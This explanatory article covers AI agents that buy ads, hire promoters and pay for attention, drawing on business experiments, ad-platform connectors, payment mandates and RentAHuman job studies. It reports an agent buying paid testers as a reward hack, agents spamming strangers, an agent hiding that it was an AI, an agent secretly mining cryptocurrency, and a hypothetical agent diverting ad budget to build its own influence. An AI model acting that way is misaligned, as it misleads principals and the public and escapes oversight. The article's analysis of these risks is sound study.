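# AI agents that buy advertising and attention

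## What it means for an AI agent to buy attention

An AI agent that had 24 hours to grow a small iPhone app spent $99.50 on fifty testers from a user-testing service and set up the job to give them an incentive to pay for the app. By the end, the app had grown from 61 to 66 users and had no new revenue.

The story comes from *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, in which the research group Bottleneck Labs describes giving OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol an app, $350 and an instruction to grow the business. This part appears under the heading "Buying fake metrics". Companies also use AI systems to place ads and hire influencers, and most of that is ordinary marketing. Agents that buy attention interest people who work on AI safety because an audience is a form of power, and software that can pay for an audience doesn't have to earn it first.

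An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a payment card. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) points out that "agent" once covered any software that carried out tasks towards a goal a human had entered. Today's agents take instructions in ordinary language and use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to plan and act on them.

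Agents vary widely in how much they do alone. In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed four levels. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) summarises them for the advertising trade. At the first level, the system only recommends. At the second, it acts once a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person intervenes, and at the fourth, it acts alone. The OECD also separates autonomy, which is acting without a person, from agency, which is forming goals and adapting a strategy to them. A thermostat acts without a person but has no strategy to adapt. The automatic bidding software that has run ad auctions for years is closer to a thermostat than to the agent with the iPhone app.

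The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts and whose money it spends.

*Paid attention* is any audience that someone gets by paying, whether through ads, sponsorship, influencers, hired promoters or, as with the fifty testers, bought users. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for jobs in the physical world, also sells campaigns that put a customer's sign on a busy street corner. The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers looked for work there and found a gig that paid $10 for listening to a podcast and tweeting about it, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up. Neither job goes through a platform's ad system, so neither faces the checks that platforms run on advertisers.

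*Sanctioned spending* is spending that serves the principal's goal by means the principal allows. The testers were meant to raise the user count, but an owner who asks for growth does not mean people who sign up because they are paid to. Bottleneck Labs called the purchase a reward hack, the field's term for scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. It is harder to tell whether the means were acceptable, because the one-line instruction to "grow this business" did not cover testers or set any limits.

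Principals can also believe that a spending limit is enforced when it is only written in the agent's instructions. Unlike a limit on the card, such an instruction does not block a payment. In *Telling an Ad Agent to Stay on Budget Is Not a Control*, Brinsa (2026) discusses a remark by Elizabeth Harden of the media agency WPP Media that humans should be in the loop for every task, and asks whether the software enforces this.

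### Paid and unpaid attention

Agents can also reach people without paying, by posting on forums and social networks or by writing to strangers. The app agent also tried to post on Reddit and Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, but bot detection blocked it, so it sent many emails to people who had signed up to test the app. It also wrote to Jeffrey Roberts, who founded a support group for patients with irritable bowel syndrome, and Roberts agreed to post about the app on his forum.

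Unpaid attention depends on the sender already having followers, a list of addresses, a reputation that keeps messages out of the spam folder, or (as with Roberts) somebody's goodwill. A new agent starts with almost none of these. It can use money instead, because ad platforms and influencers have already gathered an audience and sell access to it. A newly created account can therefore put a message in front of thousands of people within a day.

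That holds only where someone will accept the agent's money. The app agent had $350 but failed to place an ad with Apple or Meta because it could not get past sign-in errors. It then struggled to pay for the testers because it could not retrieve the security code of its virtual card.

Two later experiments offer a rough comparison of paid and unpaid reach. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents told to make money sent 2,797 emails and bought ads that appeared 76 times. Eleven genuine visitors came, and none became a customer. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests whether agents can invent their own businesses and make a profit. Its rules banned cold outreach, meaning messages to strangers who have not asked for them, and all 12 sales came through Google Ads, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). These results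 don't show that ads work better than email, because the ban removed the main alternative in the second experiment, and 76 showings are far too few to tell whether ads would have worked for the agents that relied on email in the first.

People complain about unpaid outreach, and that matters for oversight. Someone who scrolls past an ad has much less reason to ask who bought it. One of the seven agents collected hundreds of email addresses from a hiring thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and emailed the job seekers so often that one started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages. Bottleneck Labs stopped another agent's run after strangers wrote in about its spam.

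The boundary between paid and unpaid attention is a little blurred. One agent got a programmer to tweet about its code-checking service in return for a free audit. Although the agent paid no money, the audit was payment in kind, so it makes most sense to count the tweet as paid attention.

### Four cases

The form of a purchase is weak evidence of why it was made. The same Instagram ad could come from an agent whose principal told it to advertise, an agent that chose advertising to reach a broader goal, a person running a covert campaign through agents, or an agent with a goal that no principal gave it.

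The simplest case is an agent that is told to advertise. In October 2026 the newsletter Free Systems gave four teams of AI agents $100 a week each and told them to win subscribers through Instagram ads (Bohrnsen, *Building a fully automated political ads agency*, 2026). In four weeks the ads drew over 27,000 views and more than 100 subscribers. Meta, which owns Instagram, barred eight of the ads for violating its policies, so an agent can pursue the goal it was given and still break a platform's rules. Businesses also sell this kind of service. According to The FADER's *How a single AI agent can run your entire music influencer campaign* (2026), Influur's Pulse 2.0 handles influencer campaigns for record labels from the first message to the payment. The evidence for this case is strong, though Rijo notes that nearly every advertising agent released so far only makes recommendations or waits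 for approval.

An agent given a broad goal, such as growth or profit, has to decide for itself whether to advertise. This was the case for the fifty testers and for the businesses in the Andon Labs test. Each Andon Labs business started with $1,000, and the models spent different amounts of it on ads. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 advertised heavily, made 11 of the 12 sales and still lost $203 per business on average. No principal had chosen either approach. The agent still spends the money on the principal's goal, or on what it took that goal to be, though the principal may be surprised by how it does so. The evidence is direct but still limited to a few experiments with real money, each lasting between one day and a little over three.

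A covert campaign is different because the agent may be doing exactly what its principal wants, while the audience doesn't know the content is paid for. People already run such campaigns without AI. Bensinger and Thompson (2026), in *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content*, identified more than 100 people whom a progressive group had paid up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. One of them appeared on TikTok as "Drew", a young man struggling with grocery bills near Dallas. He was from Utah and later said that he did not live in Texas and that all of it was paid for. One of his videos had nearly 3 million views. Similar campaigns promoted a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and called for tighter regulation of AI.

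People ran those campaigns, but products like Pulse 2.0 automate the work of finding, briefing and paying creators. Marino and Juels discuss the general danger as a form of misuse, in which a bad actor can use agents to enlarge a harmful scheme or hide who is behind it. There is good evidence that people covertly buy posts, and tools for handing that work to an agent are on sale, but this does not establish that anyone has used an agent to buy posts covertly.

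The remaining case is an agent that spends money toward a goal no principal gave it. In a hypothetical example, an agent that manages a company's ad account diverts a few dollars a day to build a following for a profile it controls. This would be *influence-seeking*, which means gaining sway over people or institutions beyond what the assigned task needs. A somewhat similar real incident involved computing power. Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their agents had opened hidden network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency, which no human had told it to do.

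Odd behaviour with money is not enough to put an agent in this category. *Un agent AI s-a apucat să cumpere ouă, fără să-i ceară nimeni* (Dragomir, 2026) describes an agent that put 72 eggs in a user's shopping basket unasked and had no explanation when questioned. That looks like a plain error, since it is hard to think what purpose the eggs would serve.

Begging emails are a more awkward example. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen messages in six weeks from agents that wanted money from Futurism, the news site he writes for. One agent, Yun, was trying to earn its first $20. It wrote that every action drained its "internal token budget", the allowance of computing it runs on, and called looking for work "a survival mechanic". If Yun's description is right, iLands, the platform behind these agents, built that pressure into the product, and an agent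 that responds to it is doing roughly what the platform set it up to do, even if the email reads like a machine struggling to stay switched on. The evidence for this case is thin, and none of these three incidents involves an agent buying an audience.

### Why money and attention help with almost any goal

Money helps with goals as different as curing a disease, winning an election and selling candles, because it can be exchanged for whatever the plan needs next. Attention is useful in a similar way, because people who have noticed something can buy it, vote for it, donate to it or defend it when somebody tries to shut it down.

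Ads turn money into attention, but the reverse can also happen. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths, which received a wallet that held a joke cryptocurrency and raised its value to over $1 million by promoting it.

Researchers call something an *instrumental goal* if an agent pursues it because it helps with many other goals. An agent told to sell candles, if it plans well, will find that a bigger budget and a bigger following both help it sell more. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose goal came out of training slightly different from what its makers intended. Such an agent could start to accumulate influence without malice, ambition or a built-in wish for influence. Even if its final goal is harmless, the steps it takes towards that goal can do damage.

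This is why the ability to acquire resources appears on lists of *dangerous capabilities*, abilities evaluators look for because they suggest a model could do great harm. Developers also have a commercial interest in this ability. When Anthropic had a model run a small vending business in an office, it described the business as a preliminary test of "AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources" and said its concern was how useful models could be to the economy.

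Money and attention are as useful for legitimate goals as for illegitimate ones, so observers cannot easily tell why an agent is buying ads. Claude Fable 5.2 bought Google ads for a business that printed funeral programmes because its instructions were to make a profit, but the receipt would have looked the same if it had bought them for another reason.

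## How an agent pays for and runs an ad campaign

Every online ad campaign goes through roughly the same steps. The advertiser opens an account, adds a payment method, makes an ad, chooses an audience and sets a bid. The platform's software decides who sees the ad and delivers it, and the advertiser measures the response and revises the campaign. On some platforms, an AI agent can now do nearly all of the advertiser's part, though a person usually still opens the account, supplies the money and switches the campaign on.

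### Getting into the account

An ad account belongs to a person or company that has accepted the platform's terms and, in many cases, passed its identity checks. Bottleneck Labs' app agent never completed this step at Apple or Meta, so it helps if a person opens the account, signs in and then authorises the agent. According to Meta (2026), the account holder can let an agent read or manage the account, and can withdraw that access at any time. Google requires a registered cloud project with an approved level of access. In July 2026 Google also announced on its *Ads Developer Blog* that its advertising interface would require a passkey, a sign-in method that normally needs a person's fingerprint, face or PIN.

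Once an agent has access to an ad platform, it can click through the website as a person would, which is slow and breaks easily. It can also use the platform's API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program sends to another. Agencies have long used advertising APIs to manage large numbers of ads.

The newest way for an agent to use an ad platform is through a connector built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. MCP gives an AI application a uniform way to find out which operations an outside system offers, call one of them and get a structured answer (Rijo, *Explaining MCP*, 2026). The platform builds one connector, and any assistant that supports the standard can use it. *MCP Connectors for Ad Platforms* (Bhavin M., 2026) reports that by November 2026 Google, Meta, Amazon, TikTok, Microsoft, Snapchat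 and X all had official connectors and Pinterest had announced one. The important difference between these connectors is whether an agent can only read the account, which saves time, or can also change campaigns, which gives it authority over money.

Meta first let Claude and ChatGPT connect to ad accounts on April 29, 2026, as PPC Land's *Meta opens its ad system to Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports. In July it opened the connector to any developer with a Meta app. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026) says an agent can use it to create, edit and delete campaigns, build custom audiences and set up experiments. The account holder can write rules that let an agent see results but not change budgets. As of June, campaigns that an agent created through the connector started paused, according to a comparison by Digital Applied (2026).

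Amazon's connector has been in open beta since February 2026. *Introducing the Amazon Ads MCP Server* (Despins, 2026) describes a tool that builds a whole campaign from one prompt, after which the campaign "only needs review and approval". Agents can also change or delete campaigns and read billing data, but only partners that already have API credentials can connect an agent. *X Ads MCP gives Grok and Claude Code 23 tools* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ten of the 23 tools in X's connector can change an account, and that a new campaign stays paused until a person activates it.

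Google has been the most cautious of these. From October 2025 until November 2, 2026, its connector could only read accounts. Google then quietly added four tools that create ad material, upload videos and manage labels, each of which does a dry run before it commits anything. Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads MCP server gains 4 write tools, still can't change budgets*, points out that the tools are on by default, while Google's guide still described the connector as read-only. An agency that approved the connector because of that description may have given an agent more access than it meant to.

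The connector cannot change campaigns, budgets, bids or keywords, but an agent that can run code and holds the right credentials can still set a budget through Google's ordinary API. The same guide recommends a companion tool that writes code for changing accounts through that API. Agents have bought Google ads despite the connector's limits, as in the Andon Labs test.

### Paying for the ads

In the simplest arrangement, the platform keeps the principal's card on file and the agent never sees it. The platform charges the card as the ads run, so the agent spends money by raising a budget. The ad account's spending limit therefore matters more than anything about the card.

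To buy things elsewhere, an agent needs a payment method it can use itself. A *virtual card* is a card number without a physical card. The issuer can give it its own limit and expiry date, often restrict it to certain merchants, and decline any payment that breaks those terms. Bottleneck Labs' agent had one, and its trouble with the security code shows how much online checkouts are still designed for a person holding a card.

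An *agent bank account* lets an agent receive money as well as spend it. A company or person opens the account, because the bank needs a legal owner whose identity it can check, and the agent operates it through software. An agent that sells something could spend the revenue on more ads and far exceed its starting budget, unless the owner also caps outgoing payments.

An agent can pay for some things with stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers aim to keep each coin at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The x402 standard, named after the web's status code for "payment required" (402), uses stablecoins for payments between programs. When an agent requests something from a website, the site returns the code with a price and an address. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and repeats the request, and the site checks the payment before delivering. This works well for purchases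 of a few cents, such as a single page of market data, but it is much less useful for buying from a large ad platform, which will normally take payment by card, bank account or invoice.

None of these methods proves what the principal asked for. A *spending mandate* is meant to prove it with a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may buy and for how much. Google's version, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), addresses the problem that payment systems are designed for a human to click "buy", according to its documentation. In late April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes open standards (Nawrocki 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). AP2 carries the authorisation but doesn't move money (Contentbase, *What Are AP2 Mandates?*). The payment goes through a card or something like x402.

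AP2 has one mandate for what the agent buys and a linked one for how it pays. Each has two stages, according to Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer. An *open* mandate records limits, such as a budget and the permitted cards, before anyone knows exactly what the agent will buy. A *closed* mandate authorises one exact amount for one finished order. The payments company Eco explains that if a person is present, they sign the closed mandate on a screen the agent does not control. The FIDO Alliance says the version Google released with the donation added payments with nobody present. For these payments, the person signs the open mandate in advance and the agent completes purchases within its limits.

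Suppose a candle maker wants an agent to buy ads in December. In plain words, the open mandate for payment might contain these limits:

- Payee: one named ad platform
- Payment method: one named card
- Largest single payment: $50
- Total budget: $500
- Dates: December 1 to 31
- Frequency: at most one payment a day

The agent buys $40 of advertising credit each day and produces a closed mandate for every purchase. After twelve days it has spent $480. A thirteenth payment of $40 would bring the total to $520, so the payment system should refuse it, though a $20 payment would still fit.

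The thirteenth payment looks fine on its own. It goes to the right payee, from the right card, on a permitted date and for less than $50. Only a running total shows the problem, so somebody has to keep one. Farigate's mandate-checking software records the total budget and the frequency limit as evidence but does not yet enforce them across payments, according to the company's *What your agent platform must present*. If a candle maker relied on that check alone, the agent could spend more than the $500 cap.

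Advertising also fits awkwardly into a system that Google designed around shopping. A shopper approves a cart with a known price, but the cost of a campaign builds up as people see or click the ads, and platforms often charge for it afterwards. Prepaid credit, as in the example, avoids this problem on platforms that offer it.

### The ad and its audience

An agent can make the text, images and video of an ad, which advertisers call the *creative*, and load them into an account through the connectors. It can't reliably judge whether an ad suits the brand or whether a claim about the product is true, so companies that care about either tend to have a person check the ad first.

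The platform reviews ads too, but not after every change. *Best Practices*, Meta's developer guidance from March 2024, says that changing an ad's image, text, link or targeting sends it back for review, but changing its bid, budget or schedule does not. Unless the account's own spending limits prevent it, an agent could raise an approved ad's budget from $50 to $5,000 a day without Meta reviewing the ad again.

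An agent can target ads by place, age and interest, or build an audience from a list of existing customers. It can also shop for data about people. AudienceMix, which sells advertisers data on ready-made groups of people, has a connector that lets agents search its catalogue, but human traders still give final approval (Rijo, 2026, *AI buying agents gain AudienceMix data segments through an MCP server*).

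### The bid

Each time someone opens a page or scrolls a feed, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The highest bid does not always win. Platforms keep the details to themselves, but a simple version of the ranking is:

score = bid × predicted response × quality

The predicted response is the platform's estimate of how likely this person is to click. Quality is an adjustment for things like misleading ads or slow web pages. (Some platforms add the quality term instead of multiplying by it.) Take two bidders who both pay per click:

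| | Bid per click | Predicted click rate | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | $2.00 | 1% | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| Bidder B | $1.20 | 2.5% | 0.9 | 0.027 |

B wins with the lower bid because people are more likely to click its ad. In one common type of auction, the winner pays only what it needed to win. B has to match A's score of 0.020, so it pays 0.020 ÷ (0.025 × 0.9), or about $0.89 per click. A would have had to bid more than $2.70 to win. An agent can therefore buy attention more cheaply, without raising its bid, by making an ad that more people click.

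Whether $0.89 is a good price depends on what happens after the click. Suppose an advertiser gets *n* clicks at a cost of *c* each, a share *r* of those people buy, and each sale brings in a margin *m*, which is the price minus the cost of making and delivering the product. The advertiser spends *nc* and earns *nrm*, so the profit is *n*(*rm* − *c*). That is zero when:

break-even cost per click = conversion rate × margin per sale

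If 2% of the people who click buy a candle with a margin of $15, the candle maker can pay up to $0.30 per click. At $0.89 per click, the ads lose money unless about 6% buy. This calculation leaves out repeat purchases, which would justify paying more per click.

An agent with a new product doesn't know the product's conversion rate, and finding out costs money. If the true rate is 2%, there is about a 13% chance that the first hundred clicks bring no sales. An agent that gives up at that point has spent $30 and dropped an ad that would have paid for itself.

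### Software that places the bids

Most advertisers now set a budget and a target, such as spending under $10 per sale, and automatic software bids for them in each auction. A large language model would be a poor choice for bidding because an auction has to finish within about 100 milliseconds. Software that learns by trying out different bids can use up a budget in minutes.

*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou that uses a language model, but not to set individual bids. The system tries to win as much value as possible, in sales or other conversions, while keeping total payments within the budget and the cost per unit of value below a ceiling.

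Once an hour, the language model, GPT-4o, reads a summary of the budget, the results so far, the state of the market and up to three similar past situations. It then sets a few parameters, including the minimum and maximum bids and the pace of spending. Ordinary code forces these into fixed ranges, such as 0.1 to 3 times the target cost per conversion for the bid limits. If the model's output is still unusable after three retries, the system keeps the previous settings.

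Every two minutes a second layer picks one of five to ten bidding programs, favouring those that have done well in similar conditions. This layer learns as the system runs, and its worst possible mistake is choosing the wrong program from a tested set. The chosen program places the bids, using settings that stay fixed while it runs.

Suppose the target is $10 and the language model has limited bids to between 0.5 and 1.5 times that, or $5 to $15. Another rule stops each bid from moving more than about 20% from the previous one. If the previous bid was $10 and the bidding program proposes $18, the upper limit cuts the bid to $15, and the 20% rule then cuts it to about $12.

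Capping each bid limits the damage from one bad bid, but a long run of permitted bids can still exhaust a budget, so something also has to track total spending. The 20% rule is applied last, so it can briefly override a new ceiling. If the language model cuts the ceiling to $7 just after a $12 bid, the next bid will still be $9.60. Wu and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that these limits guarantee that every bid satisfies the budget and cost constraints.

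The language model seems to help. On a public benchmark of simulated auctions, HOBA scored 7.1% lower without it and 4.8% lower with a small trained network in its place. Removing the second layer lowered the score by 10.7%. In a one-week live test on 4,982 campaigns in December 2025, the share of campaigns that met their cost target, weighted by spending, rose from 90.0% to 93.2%, and the value of conversions rose by 8.1%. The calls to the model cost about $0.08 per campaign per day. The builders ran the live test themselves, but they compared HOBA with a fair baseline, a production system refined over three years.

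HOBA did worse than the older method on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day. Nearly all the Andon Labs businesses would have been in that group.

### A month of Meta ads run by Claude Code

The best public record of an agent running a whole campaign is Giorgio Liapakis's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month*. In January 2026 Liapakis, who runs an AI consultancy for marketing teams, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, $1,500 and control of a Meta ad account. The agent's job was to find subscribers for a small marketing newsletter, ideally for under $2.50 per *lead* (a person who signs up). Meta's connector did not exist yet, so the agent used the API.

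Each morning Liapakis typed one command. The agent started with no memory of the day before, so it first had the logs of all earlier days summarised. It then pulled new figures from Meta, decided what, if anything, to change, made any changes and wrote down its reasons. Every decision had to include a hypothesis, a confidence level and a condition for revisiting it. The logs came to more than 5,500 lines over 31 days, far more explanation than a human ad buyer would normally write.

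The agent spent $1,493 and got 243 leads at $6.14 each, almost two and a half times the target of $2.50. At the target price, it would have got about 597 leads for the same money.

Meta's software made many of the important decisions. The agent produced about 50 ad variants, including fake magazine covers and cardboard signs, but Meta's system hardly showed most of the formats the agent tried in the first week. Such systems generally use early results to estimate which ads people will respond to and shift spending to those, so an ad that starts slowly may never be shown widely. Rough whiteboard and notebook drawings did best among the ads Meta's system showed, but this was not a fair test of all 50 variants.

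On day 12, one whiteboard ad was bringing in leads at $1.29 each. The agent raised the daily budget by 20%, from $50 to $60, following rules it had from the start, and noted that the sample was still small.

Around day 16, many of the leads turned out to be useless. Cleaning companies and recruitment agencies had signed up, apparently because "growth" meant something else to them. The agent had the tools to check this from the first day. Liapakis gives inconsistent accounts of who raised the problem. In one passage the agent finally looks at the data, and in another Liapakis forces it to address the problem. If the second account is right, the campaign was less hands-off than the title suggests.

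The agent then wrote stricter ads, full of terms that only a professional marketer would know, and Meta's system never showed four of the five. Liapakis attributes this to the system not rewarding small variations. Another possible reason, based on the ranking formula, is that an ad most people don't understand has a low predicted response, so it loses auctions even when the few who do understand it are the people the advertiser wants to reach.

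The agent also had trouble measuring results. On day 20 the cost per lead seemed to fall to $2.26, but Meta had credited some leads to the wrong day or ad. The agent then made a rule to use seven-day averages. Daily figures can also mislead when purchases are delayed. If someone clicks on Monday and buys on Thursday, Tuesday's figures make the ad look worse than it is. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists this lag, confident mistakes and noisy alerts among the main difficulties in building an ad agent that people can trust.

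Even perfect tracking wouldn't show whether an ad caused a sale, because some buyers would have bought anyway. A *lift study* tests this by withholding the ad from a random group and comparing that group's purchases with those of a group eligible to see it. Agents can now set up these studies through Meta's connector, according to Meta's *Ads MCP Server* (2026). But a campaign of $50 a day would rarely produce enough sales for a clear answer.

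After 21 days, Liapakis changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses. The cost per lead jumped to more than $50, and the account never fully recovered, even though Liapakis undid the change a few days later. A plausible explanation is that Meta's system learns from completed sign-ups, and the new form left it with very few. The final figure of $6.14 is hard to interpret because part of it comes from this human mistake. Nobody ran the same campaign with a human buyer for comparison.

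The newsletter made no money, so there was no break-even point to base the $2.50 target on either. Liapakis had just picked the number. The agent pursued it for two weeks while the wrong people signed up.

### Standards for deals between agents

Meta, Google and Amazon each sell their own ad space on their own terms. Much of the remaining advertising, such as on news sites or streaming television, passes through a chain of agencies, trading software and publishers. Two rival standards are meant to let a buyer's agent deal directly with a seller's agent.

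A group that included Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic released the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) in October 2025. According to Rijo, it defines nine core tasks, such as finding ad space and creating a campaign. IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, has a broader set of protocols, which it named Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP) in February 2026. AAMP extends the standards that ad auctions already use, so it works with existing systems but requires developers to know them. AdCP describes what the seller's system has to do but doesn't specify how to do it.

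IAB Tech Lab's Shailley Singh lists 13 functions that both AdCP and AAMP cover (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). Singh rejects the view of some in the industry that the two fit together, with AdCP for planning campaigns and AAMP for the auctions. AAMP's buyer agent can take a brief, divide the budget, approach several sellers and negotiate prices, but it needs a person's approval before it books anything.

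In September 2026, Jochen Schlosser, technology chief at the ad software company Adform, judged that very little money was passing through either standard (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). Schlosser has an interest in the outcome because Adform has to pay engineers to support both standards, but a company that sells this kind of software has little reason to understate its use. MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) blames the argument over standards for slowing adoption. IAB Tech Lab is still adding to its standard, and its proposed common format for requests and offers between buyers and sellers was open for public comment until October 22, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes RFP-To-Buy Process For Agentic Ads, Seeks Comment* (2026).

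The number of advertisers using the platforms' own connectors is harder to estimate, because neither Meta's announcement nor Amazon's gives a figure. Schlosser thinks buyers mostly want an assistant that finds ad space for them and spares them the complicated menus, rather than autonomy.

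## How agents pay people to promote something

An agent can also reach an audience by paying a person to promote something. It then has to find the person, explain the job, check the work and send the money. An ad platform would handle much of this.

RentAHuman is the best-documented site where agents can pay people to promote something. Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched it in February 2026, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) explains that someone, usually the company or developer an agent works for, first connects the agent to the site. The agent can then search profiles by skill, location and price, or post a job and wait for people to apply. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* says the customer can choose the worker or let the agent choose. The payment stays in escrow until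 the customer approves proof of the work.

Suppose the candle maker wants 20 people to post about a new candle. Its agent could publish one job with 20 places at $10 each, describe what the posts should mention and request a link to each finished post. It would then pick 20 applicants, open their links and release $200.

It is hard for an agent to check a promoter's work. A link proves that a post exists but not that anyone saw it, and the promoter can delete the post after being paid. Screenshots are easier to fake than links. An agent can check again a week later, but it has usually paid by then.

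Paying people to promote something differs from buying an ad in several ways. The agent names a price instead of bidding in an auction, and people accept it, haggle or ignore it. Unless the two sides agree on payment by results, the agent pays the same amount whether five people see the post or five thousand. A post from someone's ordinary account also skips the platform's ad review, even where the law requires the person to disclose the payment. Followers may take the post as advice from someone they trust, which makes it more valuable to an advertiser and more misleading if the payment is secret.

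### The jobs on RentAHuman

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on February 20. The median pay was $25 per worker, and people could do about 92% of the jobs remotely.

Five of the jobs were attempts to manipulate social media. One type offered $1 each to as many as 500 people for following an account. Three of the five came from an MCP-connected account that ran giveaways for people who followed and commented. Another five jobs bought users, as the app agent did when it paid for testers. They paid people $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to register with crypto exchanges and other financial services through a referral link.

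One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page. As part of the application, the researcher followed the page and sent in a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application or paid, and so got a follower for free. Escrow didn't help because it protects workers only after someone has hired them. This was a single attempt, so it can't show how common the problem is.

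People bought fake popularity long before they could connect an agent to a marketplace. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on the freelance site Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating accounts in bulk or manipulating social media. RentAHuman adds a way for software to place the order. The followers are also real people using their own accounts, so systems that look for bot-like behaviour have little to detect.

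*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) used a larger sample, taken on May 31, and had people read every listing. Of the 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, 779 advertised a task for someone to do. About 24% of these tasks required workers to use or verify their own account on another service, and 16% required a public post. These figures include jobs unrelated to promotion, but marketing campaigns were among the categories that demanded the most from workers. A person who posts under their own name also risks their reputation, and the advertised price may not reflect that risk.

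Many of these jobs never got done. Mehta and Deshkumar give two incompatible figures for the share that found workers. The text of their paper gives 97.4%, which can't be right, because 168 of the 303 jobs were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50. They seem to have divided 295 filled places by 303 jobs, but those jobs offered 12,049 places, so the true share of places filled would be about 2.4%. A table in the same paper gives 0.8%. YeckehZaare counted 779 tasks in May, of which requesters had cancelled 404. Enough people were willing to do the work. Futurism found a $40 job to collect a package in San Francisco that had drawn 30 applications and was still undone two days later.

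*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says researchers need to repeat the early measurements on other platforms before anyone can know how common such hiring or its abuse is. That will be difficult for now, because when YeckehZaare checked two rival sites in August, one had no open jobs and the other had four.

Simple screening might catch the crudest orders. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven rules, such as flagging jobs that offer many places at a low price, which would have caught all five social media jobs. The rules flagged 52 jobs, with one false alarm. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the 303 jobs they tested them on, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. To avoid being flagged, a requester could also split an order for 500 followers into fifty orders for ten.

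### Who is hiring

About a third of the jobs in February, 99 of 303, came through the site's API or its MCP connection. Mehta and Deshkumar treat this as a minimum for automated posting, since an agent that uses a browser looks like a person. AI agents may have posted fewer than 99, though, because a person can also use the API with an ordinary script.

Some accounts showed stronger signs of automation. One posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Another system posted jobs that told people to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send the answers to a web address. Some of these addresses work only on the poster's own computer. A person would be unlikely to put such an address in a job for strangers, so software probably wrote the listings, but this doesn't show who wanted the calls made.

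Workers had almost no way to tell whether a requester was an agent. The site labelled the requester as "human" on 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP. By May, 72 of the 779 tasks had a label that named an agent or bot, but they came from only 20 displayed names. One name accounted for half of the 72, and another 13 tasks under that name had the "human" label. YeckehZaare cautions that users or the platform assign these labels, and that they don't prove an AI acted independently.

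The agent itself can also withhold information from people. Luna, an agent that runs a San Francisco shop called Andon Market, commissioned work from people and did marketing outreach, but did not tell job applicants that it was an AI. Hiring and marketing were part of its task, but an owner can want staff and publicity without wanting applicants to be misled. Who is asking also matters to someone deciding whether to recommend a product under their own name.

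### Jobs that advertise AI

The WIRED reporter Reece Rogers offered his time on RentAHuman for $20 an hour and then for $5, but no agent contacted him at either price. He then started applying for jobs. One was a $10 podcast job for an episode with RentAHuman's founder, and nobody replied to his application.

The requester accepted Rogers almost immediately for a $110 flower delivery, which was meant to look like an AI's thank-you to the makers of Claude. Wilkins, in *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, reports that Rogers felt "hoodwinked" when it turned out to be a stunt for a start-up, and he ignored the next message. The agent, Adi, sent ten follow-ups within a day, some only half an hour apart, and then wrote to his work email.

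Rogers also tried putting up Valentine's Day flyers for 50 cents each. He took a taxi to collect them, but the contact changed the meeting point during the ride, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. He earned nothing in two days. Every job he tried was advertising for an AI start-up, according to The Decoder.

Holding a sign in public became the "go-to gig" on RentAHuman, according to Wilkins in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human...*. The site's front page featured a man at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo with a sign saying that an AI had hired him to hold it. The sign promotes the idea of AI hiring people, and would be of little interest if a person had hired him. RentAHuman now sells sign campaigns, with a planning page that shows the budget next to a map of foot traffic in San Francisco. A bakery could use such a campaign to advertise bread, and it wouldn't matter much whether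 an agent or the baker had chosen where the sign holder stood.

The stunts draw attention because of the claim that an AI made the decision, so the agents' owners and the marketplace have a reason to exaggerate how much the agents do alone.

### An agent's decision or its owner's stunt

There are very few documented cases of an agent paying an influencer. In the closest case, an agent called Lobsty Klawfman offered a Mexican content creator $270 to release a lobster into the sea and post the footage.

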